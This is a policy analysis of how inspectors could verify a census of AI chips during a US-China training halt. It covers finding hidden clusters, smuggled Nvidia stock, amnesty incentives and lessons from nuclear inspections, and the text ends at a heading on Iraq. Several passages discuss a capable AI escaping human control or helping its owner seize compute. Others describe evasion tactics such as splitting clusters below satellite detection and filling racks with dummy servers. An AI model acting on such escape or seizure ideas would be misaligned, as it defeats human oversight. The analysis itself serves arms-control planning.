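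If inspectors make 500 new random visits every year and the hidden sites stay where they are, the chance of finding at least one rises from 23% in one year to 72% over five. If inspectors recognize a hidden cluster they visit only 80% of the time, the one-year chance falls to 18%. The replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that it is realistic to allow for such mistakes.

Shortening the list of buildings helps far more than adding visits. If power records let inspectors rule out 8,000 of the 10,000 buildings, and all five hidden sites are among the 2,000 left, the same 500 visits have a 76% chance of finding at least one.

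A tip works the same way. Suppose an informant who is right half the time tells inspectors that an industrial district with 200 candidate buildings contains a cluster. Inspectors visit all 200 and spend their other 300 visits at random elsewhere. If the tip is right, they find the site. If it is wrong and all five clusters are elsewhere, the random visits still have a 14% chance of finding one. The overall chance of finding a cluster is therefore 57%, up from 23% without the tip.

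These calculations assume that every hidden site is on the list of candidates. Visits to known data centers would not reveal a cluster in a disused mine, so inspectors need sources that can add sites to the list as well as remove them.

### What hidden chips could train

An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at peak. Real training runs use only part of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 35% of the peak, 100,000 H100s perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 33 days. The earlier calculation for 16 chips used a less cautious assumption, half the 8-bit speed, which would make training almost three times as fast.

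The proposed ceilings on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the time a hidden cluster needs to reach them varies enormously:

| Cluster (H100e) | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 12 hours | 5 days | 50 days |

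With a ceiling of 10^27, a cluster small enough to escape satellite detection would need most of a decade to break the agreement, so inspectors would have years to find it by other means. With a ceiling of 10^24, a cluster of 1,000 H100e would break it in a month, and satellites would probably never detect the cluster.

The higher ceilings also have a problem, because a strong model can be trained without exceeding them. DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could perform in ten days.

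The cluster's owner would also need good methods, training data and experienced staff to get a comparable model. Developers use a great deal of compute on experiments before the final run, and the ten days cover only that run. A covert project would have to divide its chips between the two. But methods spread and improve, so the amount of hidden compute that would be dangerous is likely to fall during a long halt.

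### Absolute and relative limits

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how much hidden compute an agreement could tolerate. Some take an absolute view, that any undeclared cluster able to exceed the ceiling breaks the halt. Others take a relative view, that the importance of a covert project depends on how its compute compares with everyone else's.

Scher and colleagues' draft takes the absolute view. If the fear is that a sufficiently capable system would escape human control, one such system is enough, whether the project that built it had 1% or 50% of the world's chips.

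The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario follows the relative view and does not assume that a count would find everything. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the scenario's count, which begins in 2029 with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e. Within a year it covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, by then about 2,800 H100e. About 1% of sales cannot be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners scrapped the chips. Analysts later find half of that 1% through satellite images, and the governments try to persuade the remaining owners to come forward.

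Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, gives a slightly different figure in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He writes that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a military project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better ones.

A covert Chinese project would be small compared with the rest of the world's compute. In the version of the scenario in which China attempts one, it has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that does AI research, so the covert project would have one H100e for every 200 doing research in the open. The gap then widens as declared compute grows under Plan A, reaching 60 billion H100e by 2034, according to Hamamoto's summary. The AI Futures Project gives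 the covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, and concludes that China would have no reason to try.

A reader of the project's blog objected to that conclusion, arguing that slowing the United States down could be worth a great deal to China by itself. China would then gain by signing the agreement and running a covert project alongside it, even if the project was likely to fail. The objection is a good one, because the 10% figure is the chance of winning outright, and a government could cheat for smaller gains or as insurance against cheating by the other side. But the objection leaves out what China would lose if inspectors found the project.

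Another objection is that Plan A would make almost all AI research public, so a covert project would get new algorithms without having to develop them. Plan A's authors accept this. They would slow algorithmic progress and let capabilities grow mainly through more compute, which a covert project cannot copy. This works only as long as dangerous systems need a lot of compute. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that if a university's hardware were enough to train one, agreements that don't depend on trust would become impossible, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

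The most important limitation of the relative view is that it assumes someone is ahead of the covert project. In Plan A, the declared data centers keep training better models under supervision, so a small covert project falls behind. Under a joint halt, those data centers stop that training, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e might be doing more frontier training than all the declared data centers in the world together.

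In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader suggested a more drastic agreement that would dismantle the factories that make AI chips. One of the scenario's authors replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a decisive one after a shutdown. By 2040, the project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while negotiations over how to restart dragged on.

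The reader was less worried, and gave three reasons:

- AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, and a covert project could not buy new ones if nobody was making them.
- Espionage would probably expose the project, with a likelihood of more than 70% in the reader's estimate.
- A world without large data centers and robot factories gives a hidden AI less to work with. Under Plan A, a secretly built system that was smarter than any other could help its owner seize a few percent of the enormous declared clusters and use those.

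The third argument shows that declared compute outpaces a covert project and is also something that project would want to take. The first argument, about chip failure, is weaker than it sounds, because the reader gave no failure data and many chips will last longer if their owner runs them gently. It still matters, especially for smuggled chips, because a chip that reached Shenzhen in 2024 would be five years old in 2029 and Nvidia will not repair it.

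The absolute view fits better for a joint halt on all training above the ceiling, because the other parties aren't moving forward. The relative view still helps with timing. A covert project that needs ten years to do damage is a much smaller threat to a two-year halt than one that needs ten months.

### A stock of 660,000, concentrated and scattered

One test is to assume that the census misses all 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. This is a worst case because some of these chips will turn up in declared data centers.

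Measured as a share of the world's compute, the importance of the smuggled stock depends on the year. It was about 3% at the end of 2025, more than the 1% that Plan A would allow to go untracked. In 2029, when the world total would be 200 million H100e, the same chips would be only 0.3%. But smugglers are unlikely to stop. If their share stayed at about 3%, they would have smuggled about 6.5 million H100e by then, and the census would have to find most of those to get under the 1% limit.

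On the absolute view, the arrangement of the chips matters more than the total. The table compares three arrangements, assuming the same training speed as before and 500 random inspections among 10,000 candidate buildings.

| Arrangement | Power per site | Time for one site to reach 10^24 operations | Time for one site to reach 10^26 | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
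| 1 site of 660,000 H100e | 660 MW | 1 hour | 5 days | 5% |
| 66 sites of 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 11 months | 97% |
| 660 sites of 1,000 | 1 MW | 33 days | 9 years | Nearly 100% |

The single site is the most dangerous and the easiest to see. Random visits would probably miss it, but inspectors would not need them to find it, because it would use as much power as a medium-sized power station produces and need a vast amount of cooling equipment. Somebody would also have to gather hundreds of thousands of chips from dozens of dealers and from companies already using them. The sites of 1,000 chips would not show up in satellite images, but inspectors could expect to find about 33 of them through random visits. Finding that many would show that the declaration was badly incomplete, but it would not show that anybody was running a covert project, since most of the owners might be ordinary companies.

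A government planning to cheat would hide a tenth of the stock, or 66,000 H100e, and declare the rest. With the hidden chips in one place, it could pass 10^24 operations in half a day and 10^26 in 50 days. If it split them among seven sites of about 9,400 H100e, each just below the size that satellites reliably detect, 500 random visits would have a 30% chance of finding one. The seven sites could still train one model together using distributed training, although slow connections between them would slow the training somewhat.

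Reports of actual plans fall in the middle of this range. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies planned to put 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers, many of them in the western region of Xinjiang. That averages nearly 3,000 chips per site, or about 3 MW, close to the size of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. Some sites may be much larger than average. People familiar with the US government's investigations told Bloomberg that they knew nothing of these projects and doubted that any organized network could supply more than 100,000 restricted chips to China. The low end of Epoch AI's later estimate is almost three times that. Journalists learned of these plans before American investigators did, which suggests that open sources can sometimes reveal sites that satellites would miss. But the companies were planning commercial data centers and had little reason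 to hide them from people in China.

### Inspecting laboratories as well as chips

Because small clusters are so hard to find, an agreement could also put inspectors in the organizations that know how to build advanced AI. Scher thinks a halt needs limits on both chips and research, partly because a lot of research takes very little compute. He cites a study that found developers had made about half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100e. The work took around 10^21 operations, or about four days on eight H100s at the speed assumed above. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

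Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most important advances help only at large scale, so researchers need larger clusters to find out which ideas are worth using. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could test ideas that a few people had developed on a handful of chips, which makes it more valuable than you would judge from its training times alone.

Scher lists 12 measures for declared laboratories. Full-time auditors could work inside each lab, as U.S. regulators have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all of a lab's code and tell inspectors only about violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under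 way, so several people would have to agree to lie. Inspectors could also test each lab's models for improvements that its declared work did not explain. Such an improvement might mean that the lab was using undeclared chips elsewhere.

Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers could push the frontier forward. That is few enough to monitor, and people on a payroll are easier to track than shipments of servers. He also expects a legal ban to deter most of them. He informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

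In the discussion of Plan A, one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that Chinese officials and researchers be constantly present in American labs, and Americans in Chinese labs, with strict limits on who could learn about new methods. Another reader warned that if a lab discovered a very efficient way to train a dangerous system, both governments would learn of it at once, and each could secretly use it on hidden chips. To avoid this, inspectors would have to be able to check a lab's work without learning its methods.

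Laboratory inspections also depend on knowing which laboratories exist. They would work best against established companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, whose staff, offices and models are public. A government could move a few hundred researchers to a secret site, though their former colleagues might notice their absence. Scher expects even this sign to become harder to detect as AI systems take over more of the research. A covert project would then need fewer people, and its owner could copy the AI systems doing the research onto any cluster big enough to run them.

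## Would owners of smuggled chips declare them?

Inspectors would have much less searching to do if owners of smuggled chips declared them. Whether a company would do so depends partly on whom it has deceived. If it deceived only American sellers and officials, it could report the chips to Beijing without admitting to an offense in China, and Chinese officials may already know about them, but if it also deceived Chinese officials, it would have to confess to the government that runs the count.

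### Restricted chips in Chinese public records

Chinese law gave most buyers little reason to hide their chips. It allows trade in restricted chips as long as the importer pays the border tariffs, according to lawyers consulted by the *Financial Times* and cited by the technology news site OODA Loop. The *Financial Times* article *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reports that, until the autumn of 2025, customs officers did little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the tariffs.

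Some public bodies even announced their purchases. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. For example, a state-owned research institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a communications platform from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University published a tender for two A800s to help operate a container terminal remotely.

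Earlier searches had similar results. For a *New York Times* article in August 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. The military published the notices through its official procurement channels, and many of them named Nvidia products. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on an American export blacklist (AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, 2026).

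The tenders are better evidence that buyers are open about their chips than that the chips were smuggled. Some of the chips could have entered China before the controls covered them, and a tender does not show when a chip crossed the border. The numbers are also tiny compared with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade, because it covers about six months and includes only chips that the documents mention. Public bodies, unlike private companies, have to advertise many of their purchases, so the records show little about the dealers' commercial customers.

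C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, the shipments would total about 440 chips. An inspector could use such trade data to trace a chip's route, but not to find the building where it ended up.

The western data centers planned for 115,000 restricted chips are a much larger example. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved them in the last quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Bloomberg's reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tenders and company filings. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* adds that the only company named was Nyocor, a Tianjin energy firm. The developers evidently saw no need to hide from local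 officials that they wanted chips they could not lawfully import from the United States.

If all 115,000 chips were H100s and all arrived, they would make up about a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Nobody has shown that they arrived. Still, the filings would help a census because they link a company, a place and a planned number of chips. Inspectors could visit each site and ask what the developer had installed.

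### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

Since the summer of 2025, the Chinese government has given buyers reasons to be discreet within China too. In September, its internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with US export limits (Bloomberg Government, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips*, 2025).

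Customs officers then began strict checks at major ports, looking for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both of which Washington allowed. The *Financial Times* reported that they later extended the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggling in breach of American controls. Some officials also looked into whether companies had made false customs declarations in the past. Investigators wanted to know whether some of the $17 million worth of hardware that the American trading firm Tower Research had brought in matched its customs papers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*.

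In November 2025, sources told Reuters that new data centers with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on projects further along case by case. The report, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), says it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide. It could affect many owners, because most Chinese data centers have received some state money. One project in a northwestern province that had planned to use Nvidia chips stopped before construction began. A developer who openly listed Nvidia chips in a filing a year earlier might now not want officials to ask about them.

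China's rules for the H200 also require companies to tell the government how many they need and why, and the total may be less than 200,000 (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Regulators told companies that chips Beijing wanted kept off the mainland could go to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A company that quietly moved its H200s from Hong Kong to Shenzhen could be breaking Beijing's rules even though Washington had licensed the chips.

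The government's reasons are to protect Chinese chipmakers and avoid depending on hardware it fears could be a security risk. Still, Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips despite restrictions on both sides. Some smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys, or packed chips with live lobsters, according to Quartz. Such labels could mislead customs officers on either side of the border.

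Most of the smuggled chips probably arrived before Chinese customs officers started looking for them. If the 2025 chips arrived evenly through the year, Epoch AI's yearly estimates imply that about four-fifths of the two-year total had entered China by the end of September 2025. Importers who had paid their duties by then had little to hide from Beijing. But the later rules also affect older chips, because regulators can order them removed from state-funded buildings and customs officials can reopen old declarations.

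### What the Chinese government knows and what it declares

A joint halt could start with the Chinese government in any of three positions.

If the central government knows about the smuggled chips and declares them, they go on the register with everything else. To declare them, it would have to combine information held by customs offices, local planning departments, public buyers and its own computing platform. That would be a large administrative job, but the government wouldn't have to search for the chips, at least not those whose importers and owners were open about them.

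If Beijing does not know about the smuggled chips, its declaration is honest but incomplete. Beijing and the foreign inspectors both want to find the chips, so Chinese police, tax officials and power companies can help look. The missing chips are probably spread among many companies, most of which bought them for ordinary commercial work. The danger is that one owner gathers enough chips and skilled people to train a forbidden model.

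*The government knows about the chips and withholds them.* The declaration is false, and inspectors cannot rely on Chinese records to disprove it. The government can also concentrate the chips at a guarded site and assign researchers to it. A few tens of thousands of chips withheld in this way would be more dangerous than the same number scattered among private owners.

Smuggling mainly makes it more likely that the Chinese government doesn't know about some of the chips in the country. Its files may omit chips that came in under a false description, or that a company kept after Beijing told it to stop buying. A government that wanted to deliberately withhold chips for a covert project wouldn't need smuggled ones, since it could use Ascend chips.

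But smuggled chips give a government an excuse for not declaring them. If inspectors found 5,000 undeclared H100s in a factory in Sichuan, officials could say that a private company had smuggled them in and lied about it, and the false papers from Malaysia would support this story. Officials would find it much harder to explain 5,000 undeclared Ascend chips from a monitored Chinese factory. In November 2026 reporters asked about Northwestern Polytechnical University, a state university that had reportedly bought H200s. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that she was "not aware of the specific situation" (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)). Her answer could reflect either ignorance or concealment.

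Inspectors would need to tell a government that didn't know about the chips from one that lied about them, because the first could help with the search and the second may be running a covert project. Officials' actions after the discovery would probably be better evidence than their statements. A government that had been deceived would have reason to let inspectors in within hours, hand over the company's accounts and prosecute its managers.

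### The owner's choice

Suppose Beijing orders everyone to declare their chips. An owner who cares only about money will declare if:

D − r × S > (1 − p) × V − p × F

On the left, D is what the chips are worth to the owner once declared, r is the chance that declaring them leads to American penalties, and S is the cost of those penalties. On the right, V is what the chips are worth if the owner uses them in secret and nobody finds them, p is the chance of discovery, and F is the penalty on top of losing the chips.

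D is not zero. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a strong legal market for declared chips under its proposed agreement, because owners could keep running today's models on them under supervision. An ordinary company might therefore gain only a little more from secret use than from declared use.

A company with 1,000 smuggled H100s would have paid $30 million for them at the $30,000 per chip in C4ADS's procurement records, and that price can serve as V. The other figures are invented. Suppose that supervision reduces the chips' value to $20 million once they are declared, that the penalty for hiding them is $20 million, and that the chance of discovery is 25%, roughly what one hidden site faces over five years of random inspections at the rate assumed earlier.

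Hiding is then worth 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 20 = $17.5 million. Declaring is worth $20 million if it carries no legal risk, so the company declares. If there is also a 30% chance that declaring leads to American penalties costing $15 million, the value of declaring falls by $4.5 million to $15.5 million, and the company hides its chips.

The last column of the table gives the chance of discovery above which declaring pays.

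| What happens to a company that declares | Value of declaring | Value of hiding | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the chips, with no legal risk | $20 million | $17.5 million | 20% |
| It keeps the chips but risks American penalties | $15.5 million | $17.5 million | 29% |
| Beijing confiscates the chips, with no American risk | 0 | $17.5 million | 60% |
| Beijing confiscates the chips and it risks American penalties | −$4.5 million | $17.5 million | 69% |

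In this example, confiscation would distort the count far more than the American risk. If Beijing treated a declaration as an admission of illegal import and seized the chips, owners would have no reason to come forward unless inspectors could find most hidden clusters, and random visits would find far fewer than that.

The inequality leaves out many factors, including managers' fear of prison and the choices of other owners. Managers who fear prison will give a small chance of it more weight than its cost in money suggests, whichever country threatens it. The chance of discovery also rises as other owners declare, because inspectors have fewer missing serial numbers to trace and can spend more time on each. An owner who expects most others to declare therefore has more reason to do so too.

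It also fits a commercial owner much better than a covert project. If the owner wants to build a forbidden system and thinks it would bring enormous power, V could be so large that no realistic penalty or amnesty would change the decision. An amnesty would still help inspectors by removing commercial owners from the search, since the remaining hidden clusters would be more likely to be dangerous.

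MIRI's post on covert projects includes a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. If all of those chips were smuggled, the high end would mean that owners had declared, or inspectors had found, only about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock. The low end would require them to declare or find more than 98% of it. The guess isn't based on a calculation, but its wide range reflects how much depends on whether owners decide to declare their chips.

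### What an owner risks from Washington

American prosecutors have mostly pursued the people who exported chips, not the companies that used them. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes this as a gap. It says Chinese companies operating in the United States can buy advanced chips freely, and prosecutors can charge them only with breaking export rules, not with using the technology.

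An owner in China is still at risk. The US export regulations also forbid anyone to buy, store or use a controlled item they know was exported illegally. A company whose staff never leave China may not fear arrest, but the Commerce Department can add it to a trade blacklist. That would matter a great deal to a company like ByteDance or Alibaba, which might lose access to licensed H200s and to the foreign data centers that the November 2026 rule covers. A military university already on the blacklist has much less to lose by declaring its chips.

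The owner's suppliers face a more immediate danger, because the serial numbers in a declaration would lead American investigators to them. The Justice Department says the United States seized more than $50 million worth of Nvidia hardware and cash in the investigation that included the Hao Global case. A dealer in Malaysia or California who expects a similar seizure would press customers not to declare their chips, and a customer who still needs spare parts might agree.

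Without an amnesty, owners who declared smuggled chips would be worse off than owners who hid them. A declaration would give both governments evidence against the owner and its suppliers, while a company that stayed silent would keep its chips unless inspectors found them.

### Amnesty and confidential declaration

An amnesty would work only if both governments offered it. Beijing would need to waive unpaid duties and breaches of its own purchasing rules, and let owners keep using foreign chips in declared sites. Washington would need to promise not to use declarations for prosecution or blacklisting. Both the Justice Department and the Commerce Department would have to make that promise, because neither department's promise binds the other. American export law already has a weaker version of this, since BIS counts it in a company's favor if the company reports its own violation.

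An amnesty could run for the 120 days that the draft agreement allows for compiling the register, with heavy penalties afterward. If inspectors later found undeclared chips, carelessness would be a much less plausible explanation, because the owner would have passed up a safe chance to declare them.

Confidential declaration would limit what an owner reveals, but one version of it would protect no one. Companies would report only to the Chinese government, which would give foreign inspectors the chips' locations and serial numbers but not the suppliers' names. The inspectors could still identify the suppliers from the serial numbers.

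In a better version, a neutral body would compare the two lists. Nvidia and the server builders would give it their sales records, Chinese owners would give it their serial numbers, and it would tell both governments only how many chips matched and which remained missing. American prosecutors would not learn that a particular server in Shenzhen had come through a particular firm in Johor. Both governments would still have to trust the body's staff and computers. American inspectors who later visited the site could also read the serial numbers off the machines, so the agreement would have to forbid inspectors to pass them to prosecutors.

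The main objection to an amnesty is that it rewards smuggling. A company that obeyed the rules and made do with H20s would see a competitor keep thousands of illegal H100s. Worse, buyers who expected an amnesty would pay more for smuggled chips before the halt began, because they could make them legal later. Negotiations might therefore set off a rush of smuggling and leave inspectors with more chips to count.

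Negotiators could reduce both problems, though not remove them. A cutoff date before the talks became public would exclude chips that arrived during the rush, but their owners would then have a strong reason to hide them. A fee would take away part of the smuggler's gain. In the example above, declaring without legal risk is worth $2.5 million more than hiding, so the company would pay a fee of up to $2.5 million, an eighth of the declared value of its chips, but would do better to hide them if the fee were higher. Better inspections would allow a higher fee. At a 40% chance of discovery, hiding is worth only $10 million, and the company would pay up to $10 million to declare.

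Negotiators could also limit the amnesty to owners and exclude the dealers who organized the trade. This would satisfy more of the American officials who have spent years pursuing the dealers, but it would revive the problem of customers protecting their suppliers. Owners might declare more readily if the United States prosecuted only with evidence it collected outside the census. Without the declarations, it would probably not have discovered the cases it gave up.

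An amnesty is a defeat for the United States if it mainly wants the count to help enforce export controls. The bargain may be worthwhile if the main aim is to stop a dangerous training run, because the number of chips left off the register then matters much more than how the others got into China.

### Whether concealment would outlast the controls

Smuggling has taught some people how to deceive inspectors, and they would still know how after an amnesty. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, describes the smuggling networks as well organized and adaptive. A dishonest owner could declare 4,000 chips to a census, fill half the racks with dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case, and move the servers they replaced elsewhere. The declared total would still match the sales records.

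Mistrust could also persist. American officials who have seen false end-user certificates for years may assume that a Chinese declaration is false too. Chinese companies may assume that any list of smuggled chips will eventually reach an American prosecutor, whatever the agreement promises. If so, some companies would hide chips they could have declared without penalty.

However, owners lose much of their motive to hide smuggled chips once the Chinese government has signed the agreement. The smugglers' customers wanted to train and run models without waiting for an American license. After a halt begins, they can still run existing models on declared chips, so hiding chips mainly helps those who want to break the agreement. Experience in getting a crate of servers through a Malaysian port is also only partly useful for running a 1 MW cluster for years without the neighbors, the power company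 or a former employee reporting it.

The owner's legal position inside China would change even more. A company that bought H100s in 2024 broke American law but had little to fear from its own government if it paid the duties. If it hid them after a halt, it would be defying Beijing on a commitment Beijing had made to the United States. MIRI expects leaders who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone to enforce an agreement aggressively, spend billions of dollars on better verification and accept intrusive inspections. That would raise both the owner's chance of being caught and the penalty.

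This argument depends on why Beijing signs. If Chinese leaders share the fear, they will want to find private clusters for their own safety, and will have far more power to do so than foreign inspectors. If they sign mainly to slow American companies, they may not look very hard, and a network of dealers experienced in false paperwork would be useful to them.

Getting private owners to declare their chips looks easier than getting the two governments to trust each other. Most owners bought their chips to make money, and an amnesty, permission to keep using the chips and a real threat of punishment could persuade many of them to come forward. But these measures would not convince the US government that China was telling the truth about the chips that stayed missing.

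## What incomplete declarations did to nuclear and weapons inspections

Arms inspectors have often had to check declarations from governments that had lied to them or withheld information. Four cases since 1991 help to show whether that history makes a later count unreliable. Inspectors eventually accepted most of what South Africa and Libya declared, but they could never do so with North Korea. In Iraq, the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed while inspectors were still working.

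The nuclear inspectors in all four cases came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Its first declaration, called the initial report, is the closest nuclear equivalent of a compute census.

### South Africa: counting uranium from old plant records

South Africa began secret work on nuclear explosives in 1971 and finished its first device in November 1979. By late 1989 it had six, plus the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990 the president ordered engineers to take them apart. They melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before the country's inspection agreement took effect in September 1991.

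South Africa's initial report listed the uranium but did not mention the bombs. The country had no duty to reveal past weapons work, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. Waldo Stumpf, chief executive of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The inspectors soon suspected a weapons program anyway.

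Their main task was to find out whether the country had made more bomb-grade uranium than it declared. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits it into a small amount of uranium rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with little left. Since enrichment destroys no uranium-235, the two sides of this equation should match:

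uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

South Africa's uranium-235 accounts did not balance at first, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The likely reason was that the enrichment plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but not the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, a measurement error of 0.025 percentage points throws the count off by 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

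The inspectors thought South Africa's first offer of records was insufficient, so it added accounts of imports and transfers, and of electricity use from 1980 onward. The agreement required it to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. In 1992 the IAEA found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

Inspectors also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a metal building that their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop, and they reported no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s to test a nuclear bomb, though it never tested one there, and the inspectors left without learning the site's purpose.

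South Africa's president disclosed the weapons program on 24 March 1993, one day after officials had finished destroying its documents. The IAEA's second report, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), describes what inspectors could still check. Thousands of plant records, some describing unusual chemical losses, explained most of the mismatch in the uranium account. Transfer records showed that the weapons makers had returned all the bomb-grade uranium, and the identification numbers on the surviving bomb parts matched the logbooks. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, so inspectors could not verify that amount.

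The IAEA concluded that the amount of bomb-grade uranium South Africa could have produced was consistent with the amount it declared. The work took almost two years even with a cooperative government, and a mismatch at a second enrichment plant was still unresolved. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows 120 days to compile a register of large clusters. That may be enough time, but South Africa's experience suggests that checking the register would take much longer.

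South Africa is limited evidence about incomplete declarations, because its first declaration included the uranium that mattered most. The government had concealed only that it had used this uranium in bombs. A better parallel is a Chinese company that declares all its H100s but not what it did with them. South Africa also kept the names of its foreign uranium suppliers confidential and withheld the shipping papers, and the inspectors still reached a conclusion. That supports the idea of an amnesty under which chip owners need not name their dealers.

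### North Korea: plutonium that did not match its waste

In its initial report, submitted in May 1992, North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, a common bomb material, and said workers had extracted it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. The mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should match.

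North Korea's declared plutonium did not match its declared waste. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992, two months after inspections began. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993). The declared plutonium implied more waste, and the declared waste implied more plutonium. The samples also suggested that plutonium had been extracted several times, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

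Another government gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two suspicious places at the Yongbyon nuclear center. One was a building that appeared to have a single story when inspectors briefly visited it in September 1992. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. The other place looked like a waste store. Workers had covered it with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

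In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a *special inspection*, which gives inspectors access to places outside their routine visits. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and objecting to the use of another country's intelligence. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in breach of its agreement because it had denied access, so the board did not have to prove that the extra plutonium existed.

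North Korea did not complete its withdrawal that year, but it tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA (2022) reported that it still had not been able to verify the 1992 declaration. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated the country's arsenal at a few dozen warheads.

The sampling exposed a false declaration within weeks, even though the government had prepared its story in advance. But the inspectors could not get into two sites whose locations they knew. A chip census could fail in the same way. American satellites might show a building in Sichuan with enough cooling equipment for 10,000 chips, and Beijing might keep inspectors out by calling it a military base.

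A right to inspect may also be less useful than its wording suggests. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, counts only two uses of special inspections in about 50 years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. He argues that the IAEA has in effect given up its right to special inspections by not using it. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which a government can present as voluntary. If an AI agreement relied on short-notice inspections, inspectors would probably have to carry them out routinely from the first month, including at sites nobody suspected, so that a request did not amount to an accusation.

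### Iraq: weapons destroyed without records

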